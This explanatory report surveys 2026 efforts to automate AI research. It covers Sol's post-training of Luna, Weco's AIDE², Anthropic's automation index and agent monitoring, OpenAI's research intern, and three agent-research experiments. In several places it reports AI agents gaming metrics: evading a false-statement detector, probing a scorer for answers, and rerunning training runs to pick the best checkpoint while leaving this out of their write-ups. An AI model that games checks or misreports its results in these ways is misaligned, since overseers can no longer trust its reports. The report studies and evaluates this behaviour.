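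Two days after the launch, her colleague Jason Liu narrowed the claim. Most of the configuration already existed, because OpenAI had used it for Sol's post-training. Sol had to adapt it to a smaller model and run the job. Liu estimated that this would have taken "two staff researchers maybe an extra two weeks", which he still considered a huge deal. That is about four weeks of one person's time, though some of it might have been spent waiting for runs to finish.

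Outsiders wondered whether even this account overstated Sol's role. Nikola Jurkovic, an AI researcher, publicly asked OpenAI whether Sol had made small changes to existing files and started a run in a controlled environment, separate from the training of the Luna that customers use. Ted Sanders of OpenAI replied that Sol had not come close to rebuilding the company's infrastructure or data from scratch, but had done much more than press a play button, and that skilled employees used to manage this task. He did not say whether the released Luna came from Sol's run.

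The only check in the prompt was one Sol made itself, of whether the job was running, which is much easier to pass than a check of whether the recipe was good. A stronger check would compare Sol's Luna with one that people had configured. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives Luna's test scores but no such comparison. The case is therefore good evidence that an agent can take over a real step of model development from a loose request, but weak evidence of how well Sol did it.

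Luna is also worse than Sol at post-training, the work that Sol did for it. On the RSI Index, OpenAI's collection of AI research tasks, Sol scored 57.9 percent and Luna 41.9, almost the same as the previous generation's GPT-5.5. On the test of post-training another model, Sol scored 50.3 percent and Luna 29.6. Luna's lower scores are not a failure, because OpenAI built it to be cheap. But if Luna took over the post-training of the next model, that model would have a weaker trainer than Luna had. OpenAI judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that none of the three models in the family reached the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement.

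Later that month OpenAI reported that Sol had also made itself cheaper to run. According to MINT Research's newsletter, Sol rewrote kernels that OpenAI uses to serve the model to customers, which cut serving costs by 20 percent. Sol also redesigned its small "draft" model, which raised the efficiency of text generation by more than 15 percent. The draft model guesses the next few words so that Sol can check them all at once, which is faster than producing them one by one.

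In this case, Sol was both the model making the improvements and the model being improved, and OpenAI's researchers use it every day. Because each task costs 20 percent less, a fixed budget buys 25 percent more of Sol's work, including work on the next model. But the work is no better than before, and the next round of optimization can save little on a kernel that is already close to the chip's limits.

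### AIDE², an agent that rewrote a research agent

On 14 July 2026, Weco AI, a start-up that develops AI research agents, claimed that its system AIDE² was the first experimental evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement. AIDE² leaves an agent's language model unchanged and rewrites its harness, the surrounding code that controls the model's input, what it tries next and which result it submits.

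Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, explain the system as two loops. In the inner loop, an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash receives some code and a number to improve, such as the accuracy of a small model. It tries one change after another until it has spent a fixed sum of money, and then hands in one solution. In the outer loop, a second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, reads the code and grades of earlier inner agents and rewrites the best of them. The rewrite takes over if it gets a higher grade, which is the average

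g = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

where T is the number of tasks and each r is a solution's score on hidden data. While it works, the inner agent sees only a separate public score. Because the budget is fixed, a version cannot win by spending more.

Weco's staff chose the tasks, wrote the scoring and supplied the starting agent, a stripped-down version of an earlier product. The system then ran for eight days without them. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which each raised the best score, taking it from 0.703 to 0.778. The agent that Weco's own engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The system accepted two rewrites in one further run and four in another.

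The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring attempt, and most of its prompts contained the full history of the run. The final agent divided its effort among five styles of solution, from conservative to aggressive. Every five steps it also tried its best solution under a different style, in case the current one had stopped producing improvements. It worked from short summaries, and on two of the later tests its prompts were about fifty times shorter, which saved money for more attempts.

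The best of a hundred noisy grades will always look like some progress, so tests that were not used to select it are better evidence.

| Test | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| Machine-learning contests (MLE-Bench), average percentile | 67.8 ± 0.6 | 72.2 ± 1.1 | 70.8 ± 0.7 |
| Research code (FML-Bench), percent improvement | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
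| Weather forecasting, gain in skill | 0.26 ± 0.21 | 0.79 ± 0.01 | 0.40 ± 0.19 |

The final agent clearly beat the starting one. It also beat the human-built agent outright in the programming contests and roughly matched it on machine learning and research code. The striking weather result comes from only three attempts at a single task.

Srikanth and colleagues also checked for false speedups. They had the agents write faster kernels, which the agents could time only in isolation, and then put those kernels into real training programs. They counted a speedup as false if less than half of it remained in training or if the kernel crashed. The starting agent's speedups were false in 55 percent of the 38 cases, the final agent's in 32 percent and the human-built agent's in 39 percent. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) gives higher figures from Weco's July announcement, 63 percent for the starting agent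 and 34 percent for the final one.

The fall is encouraging because nobody had selected for it. But a third of the cases were still false, and the final agent and the human-built one differed by about three cases. The hidden scores were also important, because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the public score. A laboratory that relied on the score the agent could see would have accepted many of them.

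One of the accepted changes altered the scoring. On one task, a single failed test case crashed the whole scoring script, and the final agent contains a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as an agent repairing a broken test instead of exploiting it. That seems right, but the repair presumably also raised the agent's score, and somebody needs to review the patches when an agent can change how it is scored.

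卡皮巴拉在硅谷 describes Weco's four-level scale for such systems. At level 0, an AI can run the loop, but people would improve the system faster by hand. At level 1, the loop is a better use of resources than human development. Level 2 requires the improved agent to be better at making improvements than the previous one, and level 3 requires progress to keep accelerating on the same budget. Weco claims only level 1 and, according to Noqta, wrote that it was "not near an intelligence explosion".

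Whether even level 1 was reached depends on how one counts. The comparison of eight days with two years leaves out that the outer agent, which wrote all 99 rewrites, was the one Weco's engineers had spent those two years building.

During the eight-day run, the improved agents did none of the editing. The outer agent, which stayed as its engineers had left it, edited each accepted version in turn. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They used the best agent from the first 50 steps as the editor in three runs and compared these with three runs by the human-built editor. The average final grade was 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-built editor. The improved agent got near its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the researchers called the result inconclusive because there were only three runs on each side, and more runs would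 have cost too much.

AIDE² looks the most like Yudkowsky's seed AI of all these systems. But Yudkowsky required each improvement to make the next one easier, and the ignition test did not establish that AIDE²'s improvements do this.

### Who made the next improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI published in 2025, produced more positive results. It keeps a collection of coding agents, picks one and has it rewrite its own code after reading a record of its failures. The language model again stays fixed. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that the share of SWE-bench problems it solved rose from 20 to 50 percent. The score reached only 39 percent when the researchers used a fixed agent to make the changes. Nineteen points of the gain therefore needed no recursion, and the other eleven seem to come from letting improved agents make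 the changes. The eleven-point figure is rough because runs of this kind vary a good deal. When the goal was to reduce false statements, the system sometimes evaded the detector for them instead of reducing them.

| Case | What got better | Who made the next improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Neural architecture search, 2016 | Networks that recognise images | The same search, with its learning rule unchanged |
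| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | A kernel for training Gemini | AlphaEvolve, which gained little from the faster kernel |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, 2025 | A coding agent's harness | The improved agents, with a measured benefit |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Its own training and deployment | OpenAI's staff with newer models, benefit unknown |
| Sol and Luna, 2026 | A smaller, cheaper model | Not Luna, which is weaker at this work than Sol |
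| Sol's own serving, 2026 | The cost of running Sol | Sol, cheaper but no more able |
| AIDE², 2026 | A research agent's harness | The human-built agent; the improved one did about as well in a test |

The loops that repeated many times all worked on something small and quick to test. AIDE², for example, averaged about two hours a step. A loop that includes building a new model takes months, because the model has to be trained and released. Ord argues that this "generation time" is pivotal to how any intelligence explosion would unfold.

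A better harness can still make a large difference. With the same budget on the programming contests, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the final AIDE² harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the original one. On the machine-learning contests, however, the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance. Wen likewise finds that some systems across the field have improved how they produce later updates in restricted settings, but that no study has yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

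## How Anthropic and OpenAI measure AI's share of their research

Sol's post-training of Luna was one of the many jobs that go into a new model. Measuring AI's current share of the work requires a list of those jobs, and the standard list is too coarse. Economists who study automation in the United States use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 occupations and their tasks. Its closest match to a researcher at an AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first of that occupation's 15 tasks is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI objected in June 2026 that this task covers almost everything an AI engineer does, and published a list for AI research and development alone.

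### Epoch AI's tasks and levels

Epoch AI divided each of the list's six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, into smaller tasks. The running phase, for example, includes keeping the clusters of chips healthy, keeping the service stable for customers, and monitoring training runs to catch and fix problems as they appear. Epoch AI split a task wherever AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times. It divided decisions that require research "taste", such as whether to scale up a post-training recipe, especially finely because people disagree about them.

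The full scale for rating how far AI automates each task has six levels.

| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI occasionally helps with a lookup, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
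| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

The line between levels 3 and 4 matters most for the companies' figures. Suppose a new model answers questions in French worse than the last one did, and a researcher wants to know why. At level 3, she tells Claude which two training runs to compare, reads the result, decides that the mix of data looks suspicious and asks for another comparison. At level 4, she asks Claude to find the cause, and Claude chooses the comparisons, runs them and gives her an explanation. She notices that Claude never ruled out a fault in the French test itself, asks it to try again and accepts the second answer. Claude has led this task, although she chose the question and caught a serious mistake. At level 5, Claude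 would find the cause and correct the data, and she might never look at its work.

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. It also warns that the list describes how people do research today. AI systems might not need to write a memo summarising their findings if they have other ways of sharing them, so a task like this could stay at a low level without slowing research. And if future systems make progress in ways that don't resemble current research, the ratings could stay the same while progress speeds up.

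### Anthropic's index

Anthropic applied these levels to its own work in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes the procedure in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude already leads 26% of internal AI research and development").

Anthropic began with a sample of about 15,000 tasks from its staff's work in July, drawn from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. The company grouped the tasks into 542 broad and narrow categories, 378 of them at the narrowest level. A Claude agent then gathered evidence on how staff carry out each kind of task and how much Claude contributes. A separate Claude model read that evidence and assigned a level.

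By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at level 5. So at least 64 percent was at level 3, where a person still directs the work closely and makes the decisions.

"Leads" is easy to misread in a headline such as Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). In ordinary English, the person who leads a project usually decides what it is for. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude can lead a task that others chose and have to approve. Good's ultraintelligent machine would also have to choose the task.

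The growth is still striking, and some readers have extrapolated from it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a forecast by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes near full automation by the end of that year. The mid-2027 prediction is the safer one, because most of the work is already one level below "leads". The prediction of near-full automation has no trend to extend, since the share at level 5 has so far been zero. Experts already disagreed about this kind of evidence before the index existed. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reported from an expert workshop that some observers see AI's growing part in the research pipeline as a sign that full automation is coming, while others do not.

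### Claude's ratings of Claude

Because a Claude model rates how much Claude contributes, Anthropic compared the model's ratings with those of its staff. It found that they matched exactly in 59 percent of cases, whereas pairs of staff matched each other in 35 percent.

It seems odd that a model should agree with people more often than they agree with one another, but this is what would happen if the model's ratings fell in the middle of theirs. Suppose each employee independently picks the same level as Claude 59 percent of the time and otherwise strays in some direction of their own. Two employees will then both pick Claude's level in

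0.59 × 0.59 ≈ 0.35

or 35 percent of cases, plus a few more where they happen to stray in the same direction. So the two figures fit together, and on this reading Claude is a steadier rater than any one employee.

Exact agreement of 59 percent is still modest. So much of the work is at one level that two raters assigning levels at random, in the proportions Anthropic reported for August, would match about half the time. The 26 percent figure therefore depends heavily on how a rater separates level 3 from level 4. It would fall to 13 percent if a stricter rater moved half of the level 4 work down, and rise to about 42 percent if a more generous one moved a quarter of the level 3 work up.

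A more awkward problem is that Claude and the staff could be wrong in the same direction. The evidence comes from written records, and an agent records nearly everything it does, while a researcher who decides over lunch to abandon an approach may leave no record. Ratings based on this evidence would tend to overstate Claude's contribution, increasingly so as staff moved more of their work to agents. This bias could explain some of the rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

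At level 4 a person is supposed to supervise, but if that person approves results without reading them, the work is effectively at level 5. Anthropic published figures on its oversight of agents alongside the index. IT之家 reports that agents on its systems made more than a billion decisions in August, and that a live monitor blocked about 0.002 percent of them, or over 20,000. Other monitors check finished work and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. People review the 50 or so most urgent, about one in 2,000 of those flagged. These checks are in addition to each employee's supervision of their own agents, which is what level 4 refers to and is much harder to measure.

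The index avoids some weaknesses of the staff survey that Anthropic relied on in its February risk report. It does not require anyone to imagine working without AI, and it captures partial automation, which METR had criticised the earlier argument for neglecting. But all its data come from one company's records, which the company's own model interpreted. Anthropic says it will give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, so that they can monitor measures such as these. It also says it expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down.

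### Two tests of research skill

The index measures what staff hand over to Claude, which depends on habit and trust as well as ability. In June, Anthropic had published two tests that measure ability directly, one on carrying out an experiment with a fixed goal and the other on deciding what to do next.

Anthropic gives every new model the same optimisation task. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

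The code that trains a real Claude model is unlikely to see a 52-fold speedup. Anthropic notes in a footnote that the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and engineers have presumably removed most of the obvious waste from a program that runs on thousands of expensive chips. The comparison between models is more informative than the size of the speedup, because the starting code stayed the same. Anthropic gives no figure for how far a person would get in a week, so the test establishes only that Claude is much better than a person who has an afternoon. That is impressive, but this is also the kind of work that suits an AI system best, with a single number to improve and a quick test after every attempt.

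Most research decisions have no such number. For the other test, Anthropic selected 129 moments from real Claude Code sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating an open question, such as why a training run kept crashing. At each moment, the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction before the session got back on track. Each Claude model was given only the work up to that moment and had to propose the next step. A separate Claude, which had access to the rest of the session, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

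Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time, a difference of about 17 moments out of 129. Chance alone could move either figure by eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic had chosen moments at which its staff did badly, so the 64 percent does not mean that Claude has better research judgement than they do. As a check on the judge, the company repeated the test on 127 other moments at which the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge rated the models' proposals better only about 20 percent of the time. This is some evidence that the judge did not simply prefer Claude's ideas, since a judge that did so would have favoured them here too.

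The two results also allow a rough estimate of what would happen in ordinary work. If a fraction p of a researcher's decisions are poor ones and the rest are strong, Claude's proposal is better in a share of cases equal to

0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

This reaches one half only when p is about 0.68, so Claude would have the better idea most of the time only if researchers went wrong at more than two decisions out of three. Claude could still usefully advise a researcher who suspects that she is stuck. But she does not know which of her decisions are wrong, and if she always followed Claude's advice, she would give up many good decisions to avoid the bad ones.

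The check also cannot remove a bias in Claude's favor. The judge has read what went wrong with the researcher's choice, but nobody carried out Claude's proposal, so the judge cannot see whether it would have gone wrong too. Anthropic treats the result as an early signal, which seems fair.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, eleven days before Anthropic published its index, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". The previous autumn, it had set a deadline of September 2026 for this goal. By "research intern", OpenAI means a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of them long enough to occupy a skilled researcher for a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

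An intern in this sense does not need its own ideas, because someone else defines the task and stays in charge. OpenAI also does not say how many of the multi-day tasks the system must complete, or how much help it may have. The announcement is therefore better evidence that OpenAI thinks its agents have become useful for research than that they have passed a particular test.

OpenAI's data show that its agents still need human help with many longer tasks. An AI classifier examined tasks that researchers had given to coding agents, estimated how long each would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

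An intervention might be a one-line reminder or a complete change of plan, and this figure does not separate the two. The success rates also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If those tend to be the vaguer tasks, the published rates will overstate success in research generally.

OpenAI reports that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Both are counted in eight-hour days, so agents run for almost 25 hours for each day that a person works. If every researcher kept a single agent running day and night, the ratio would be 3. Total agent time had overtaken human working time only in June, so the growth was fast. But the ratio doesn't measure what the agents accomplish, since an agent that runs all night and makes no progress adds as much to it as one that runs all night and finds a bug.

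AI use varies widely among OpenAI's researchers. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

To see what the agents were doing, OpenAI sorted the tokens they produced (the word fragments that models read and write) by Epoch AI's phases. Every kind of work had grown since January. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category at the start of the year and kept growing. Technical help and the monitoring of runs also increased notably. High-level planning remained a very small share of the tokens. OpenAI says people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether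 to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

Tokens are a poor measure of planning, however. A decision to drop a project can take one sentence, while a script can run to hundreds of lines, so agents could make many of the important decisions and still produce few planning tokens. OpenAI's account of what its staff do is more convincing on this point than the token count.

The best evidence that agents are giving more technical help is that researchers now seek less of it from colleagues. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other channel staffed by people that took up the traffic. The decline suggests that researchers found the agents' answers at least somewhat useful.

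OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. It does not credit the agents with the whole increase, because the company's computing power also grew substantially over the same period.

### Why the companies' figures do not compare

Anthropic applied Epoch AI's automation levels to its own categories of work, while OpenAI used Epoch AI's phases to sort what its agents wrote. OpenAI doesn't report the share of work at each automation level. Anthropic's 26 percent is a fraction of all the work it measured, including work that people do. OpenAI's breakdown covers only its agents' output, and its ratio of 3.1 compares hours.

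In a hypothetical example, two laboratories each complete 100 research tasks in a day. In the first, AI leads 26 tasks and spends ten minutes on each, for a total of 4 hours 20 minutes. In the second, AI leads only two tasks but runs for 24 hours on each, for a total of 48 hours. The first laboratory is 13 times as automated by Anthropic's kind of measure, which counts tasks, but the second is about 11 times as automated by OpenAI's, which counts running time.

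OpenAI's figure for interventions doesn't measure how often its agents lead tasks. A researcher who corrects an agent once and then approves its work has intervened, but the agent may still have led the task by Epoch AI's definition. Comparing "over half needed help" with "Claude leads 26 percent" therefore doesn't show which company is ahead. Comparing their shares of AI-written code wouldn't show this either, given the general problems with line counts.

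A proper comparison would need the same tasks and the same raters at both companies. Epoch AI proposed its list partly for this purpose. It suggested that developers use the list when they describe new models, and that researchers either survey staff on the uplift they get for each task or classify records of AI use by task. OpenAI later classified its tokens in a similar way. OpenAI says it wants shared standards of measurement and a law requiring companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

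METR's assessment of Anthropic instead measured how fast the company's models improve. This avoids having to decide who led which task, but the result depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 with the addition of recent internal models, which outsiders normally cannot test. According to Lorica, it falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other laboratories. Measuring a faster pace also does not show what caused it, and even close access did not remove that difficulty. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

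By December, the two companies had at least published one measure of the same kind. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss in November, going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's record on 4 December (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Loss measures how well a model predicts text before post-training begins. If the model gives the N correct next tokens the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

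loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.1. Better models have lower losses, but two companies' figures are directly comparable only if they come from the same text and count tokens the same way. Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it would not change if Claude or Sol greatly improved that part of its successor's training. An idea that does lower the loss lowers it by the same amount whether a person or an AI system thought of it.

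## Experiments that gave agents an AI research project

Anthropic's and OpenAI's records describe research in which staff choose what to hand over and can step in when an agent goes wrong. In 2026, three groups published experiments that tested how far agents get without staff by giving them a whole project and leaving them to work. The agents far outperformed the comparison researchers in one experiment but fell well short of human work in the other two.

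### A weak teacher and a strong student

If AI systems become more capable than the people supervising them, those people will sometimes give them wrong guidance. To study whether a strong model can still learn the right lesson from such guidance, researchers use a small model in place of the people. The small model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from the labels. In the main task of *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, each example was a pair of chatbot answers, and the model had to predict which one people had preferred.

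The teacher's accuracy is the floor, since a student that does no better has gained nothing. The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. The score is

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of the pairs right and the ceiling is 80 percent. A student that gets 64.6 percent right has recovered 23 percent of the gap, and one that gets 79.4 percent right has recovered 97 percent.

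Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 23 percent. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings and a server that returned a score for every attempt. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached 97 percent. The experiment cost about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked.

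Some of the agents' methods were simple. One ranked the training examples partly by whether the teacher had given similar examples the same label, then trained the student on only the top half. This method recovered 75 percent of the gap.

The comparison favoured the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning known methods while the agents could invent new ones. People also helped the agents at the start by giving each a different, deliberately vague direction. Without this help, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had, instead of four times. Agents that had to follow a fixed workflow did worse than agents left to organise themselves.

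The agents also cheated. They could submit unlimited attempts, so an agent could change its answer to one test question, resubmit, and learn the correct answer from whether the score went up. On a maths version of the task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the offending entries.

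A method that works on one pair of small models is useful to a developer only if it also works elsewhere. The agents' best method recovered 94 percent of the gap on maths problems and 47 percent on coding, still twice the human result. Their second-best method recovered 75 percent on maths but made coding performance worse. Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its commercial models. The score rose by half a point, which could easily be chance.

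Anthropic calls the method in that last trial the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78 percent of the gap. The trial therefore does not show how the 97 percent method would do on a large model. Wen and colleagues suspect they had not found a good way to elicit what Sonnet 4 had already learned about people's preferences. Anthropic also concluded that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

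Anthropic chose the problem because it suited automation unusually well, and said most alignment problems are much less tidy. A follow-up, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, also used measurable goals. In it, Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks of faults such as deception and sycophancy.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents projects with no score to improve. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the researchers who wrote it then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

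One question was whether a language model's "persona" can be broken into separate traits that people control by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when new data differed from the old in a way that made the model less accurate, and stay silent when the difference was harmless. It had to do this without access to the right answers.

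The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 to spend on the model, a separate computing allowance for experiments, and web access. On a scale where 6 is a strong accept, the authors gave the persona paper a 2 and the alarm paper a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and the researchers had to fix only one software fault for them. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

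The agents' first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the authors' own early approaches. The problems began when those ideas ran into difficulties. The persona agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but settled on the first after five hours because it gave some positive results. The alarm agent ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly on small or artificial tests, and never tried another. It then wrote a paper arguing that the model's inner workings offered no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

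Each agent could send its draft to a second AI agent that saw only the paper and a review form. In about fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less rather than starting again, although both had plenty of time and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

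Kirgis and colleagues identified five failings from the agents' logs: poor judgement of what makes a good paper, uncreative responses to setbacks, reluctance to abandon a dead end, a weak grasp of time and money, and a tendency to drift from instructions. They disagreed about the cause of some of these. For example, one blamed a lack of creativity for behaviour that another thought came from an agent being locked into an early belief.

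They repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex software, in case the first agents' software had held them back. Sol had the opposite problem with its budget, using up the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the one it chose. It found a set of real data that had changed over time, which the first agent had barely used, but it made no new contribution either.

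The study covered only two questions, a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions themselves, and were co-authors of the study. The core team was known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and it disclosed this bias. It published the reviews, along with the logs from the project whose original paper had since come out, so others can check much of its interpretation.

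A more serious gap is that no person attempted the same projects in six days. The original authors had taken months, and a good researcher new to the subject might also have written a paper that deserved rejection in the same time. However, the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning, and the deadline doesn't explain a paper's flaws if the agent stopped with money and time left.

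### Inventing a training method

In Epoch AI's experiment, the agents again had a score but still had to come up with a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours on AI chips to invent a better method of post-training, with no internet access. Epoch AI compared their gains over a strong existing method with those of a human invention that neither model had seen.

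That invention, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), addresses a weakness of reinforcement learning. A model that writes a faulty program usually gets one score for the whole attempt, so it learns that the program failed but not where. Running the program often produces an error message too. The new method, called SDPO, shows the model its attempt again along with the message, then trains it to write from the start what it would have written if it had seen the message. This gives the model feedback on each part of the program.

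Sol's method initially appeared to achieve 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains that broke the rules of the task. Even this smaller gain seems to have come from techniques already in Sol's knowledge. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. That result may understate what Anthropic's staff can get from their models, because Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues mention.

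Both models claimed more than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points from run to run. The best of ten runs will then average about 53, so reporting only that run will make the method look like an improvement. The models' working notes show that they understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model) but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up entirely.

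While Epoch AI was finishing the study, newer models appeared whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO. It did not credit the method, although it had searched the code it was given for the method's name. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 fell short in a separate trial even with the paper's full text. So besides coming up with the idea, the models had trouble making it work.

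### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Score to raise | Judge | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervision, April | Yes | A scoring program, with checks for cheating | Two researchers tuning known methods for a week | 97 percent of the gap, against 23 |
| Unpublished questions, July | No | The papers' authors | The standard of a leading conference | Two rejections |
| New training method, October | Yes | Epoch AI's staff, from scores and transcripts | One successful published method | 15 percent of its gain for Sol, none for Fable 5 |

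When research is scored, an agent can try an idea, check whether the score improves and repeat this for hours, so it can make up for poor judgement about which ideas to try by trying many. AIDE² and Anthropic's own speed-up test also worked this way. So did *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, in which Fable 5 and two other models tried to cut the time needed to train a small image-recognising network. Fable 5 led both in speed and in exploiting the letter of the rules.

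An agent working on an open question has no score that shows when it has given up on an idea too early. The AI reviews partly made up for this, but an agent cannot tell from a "weak reject" which of six abandoned approaches deserved more time.

Epoch AI's agents had a score to improve and still failed, so having a score doesn't ensure success. Success also depends on how much room there is for improvement and how long each attempt takes. In the weak-supervision experiment, known methods had closed less than a quarter of the gap, and training one small model took less than two hours. Epoch AI's agents, by contrast, had to beat a method that was already strong.

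Epoch AI's agents also faced a much harder human comparison. Two researchers' week of tuning is roughly an ordinary week's work, but Epoch AI chose SDPO after it was already known to be a success. If fifty teams look for a better training method and one finds it, an agent as good as the typical team will score close to zero against the winner. Epoch AI's result is therefore good evidence that the agents' inventions fell short of the best recent work, but weaker evidence that the agents did worse than most researchers would have.

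The results also depended on who judged them. Someone who trusted Sol's and Fable 5's write-ups would have counted two successes. Other groups have sent AI-written papers to conference reviewers who do not know that an AI wrote them. This removes one bias, but such reviewers have only a few hours and are often not specialists. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the one that is accepted.

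Sol behaved differently in its two experiments. On the alarm question, it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. In Epoch AI's test, it inflated its score and did not report doing so. This is only one run of each kind, but it is consistent with the weak-supervision experiment, in which agents with a metric to improve cheated in ways nobody had foreseen. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind in their runs, which had no metric to inflate.

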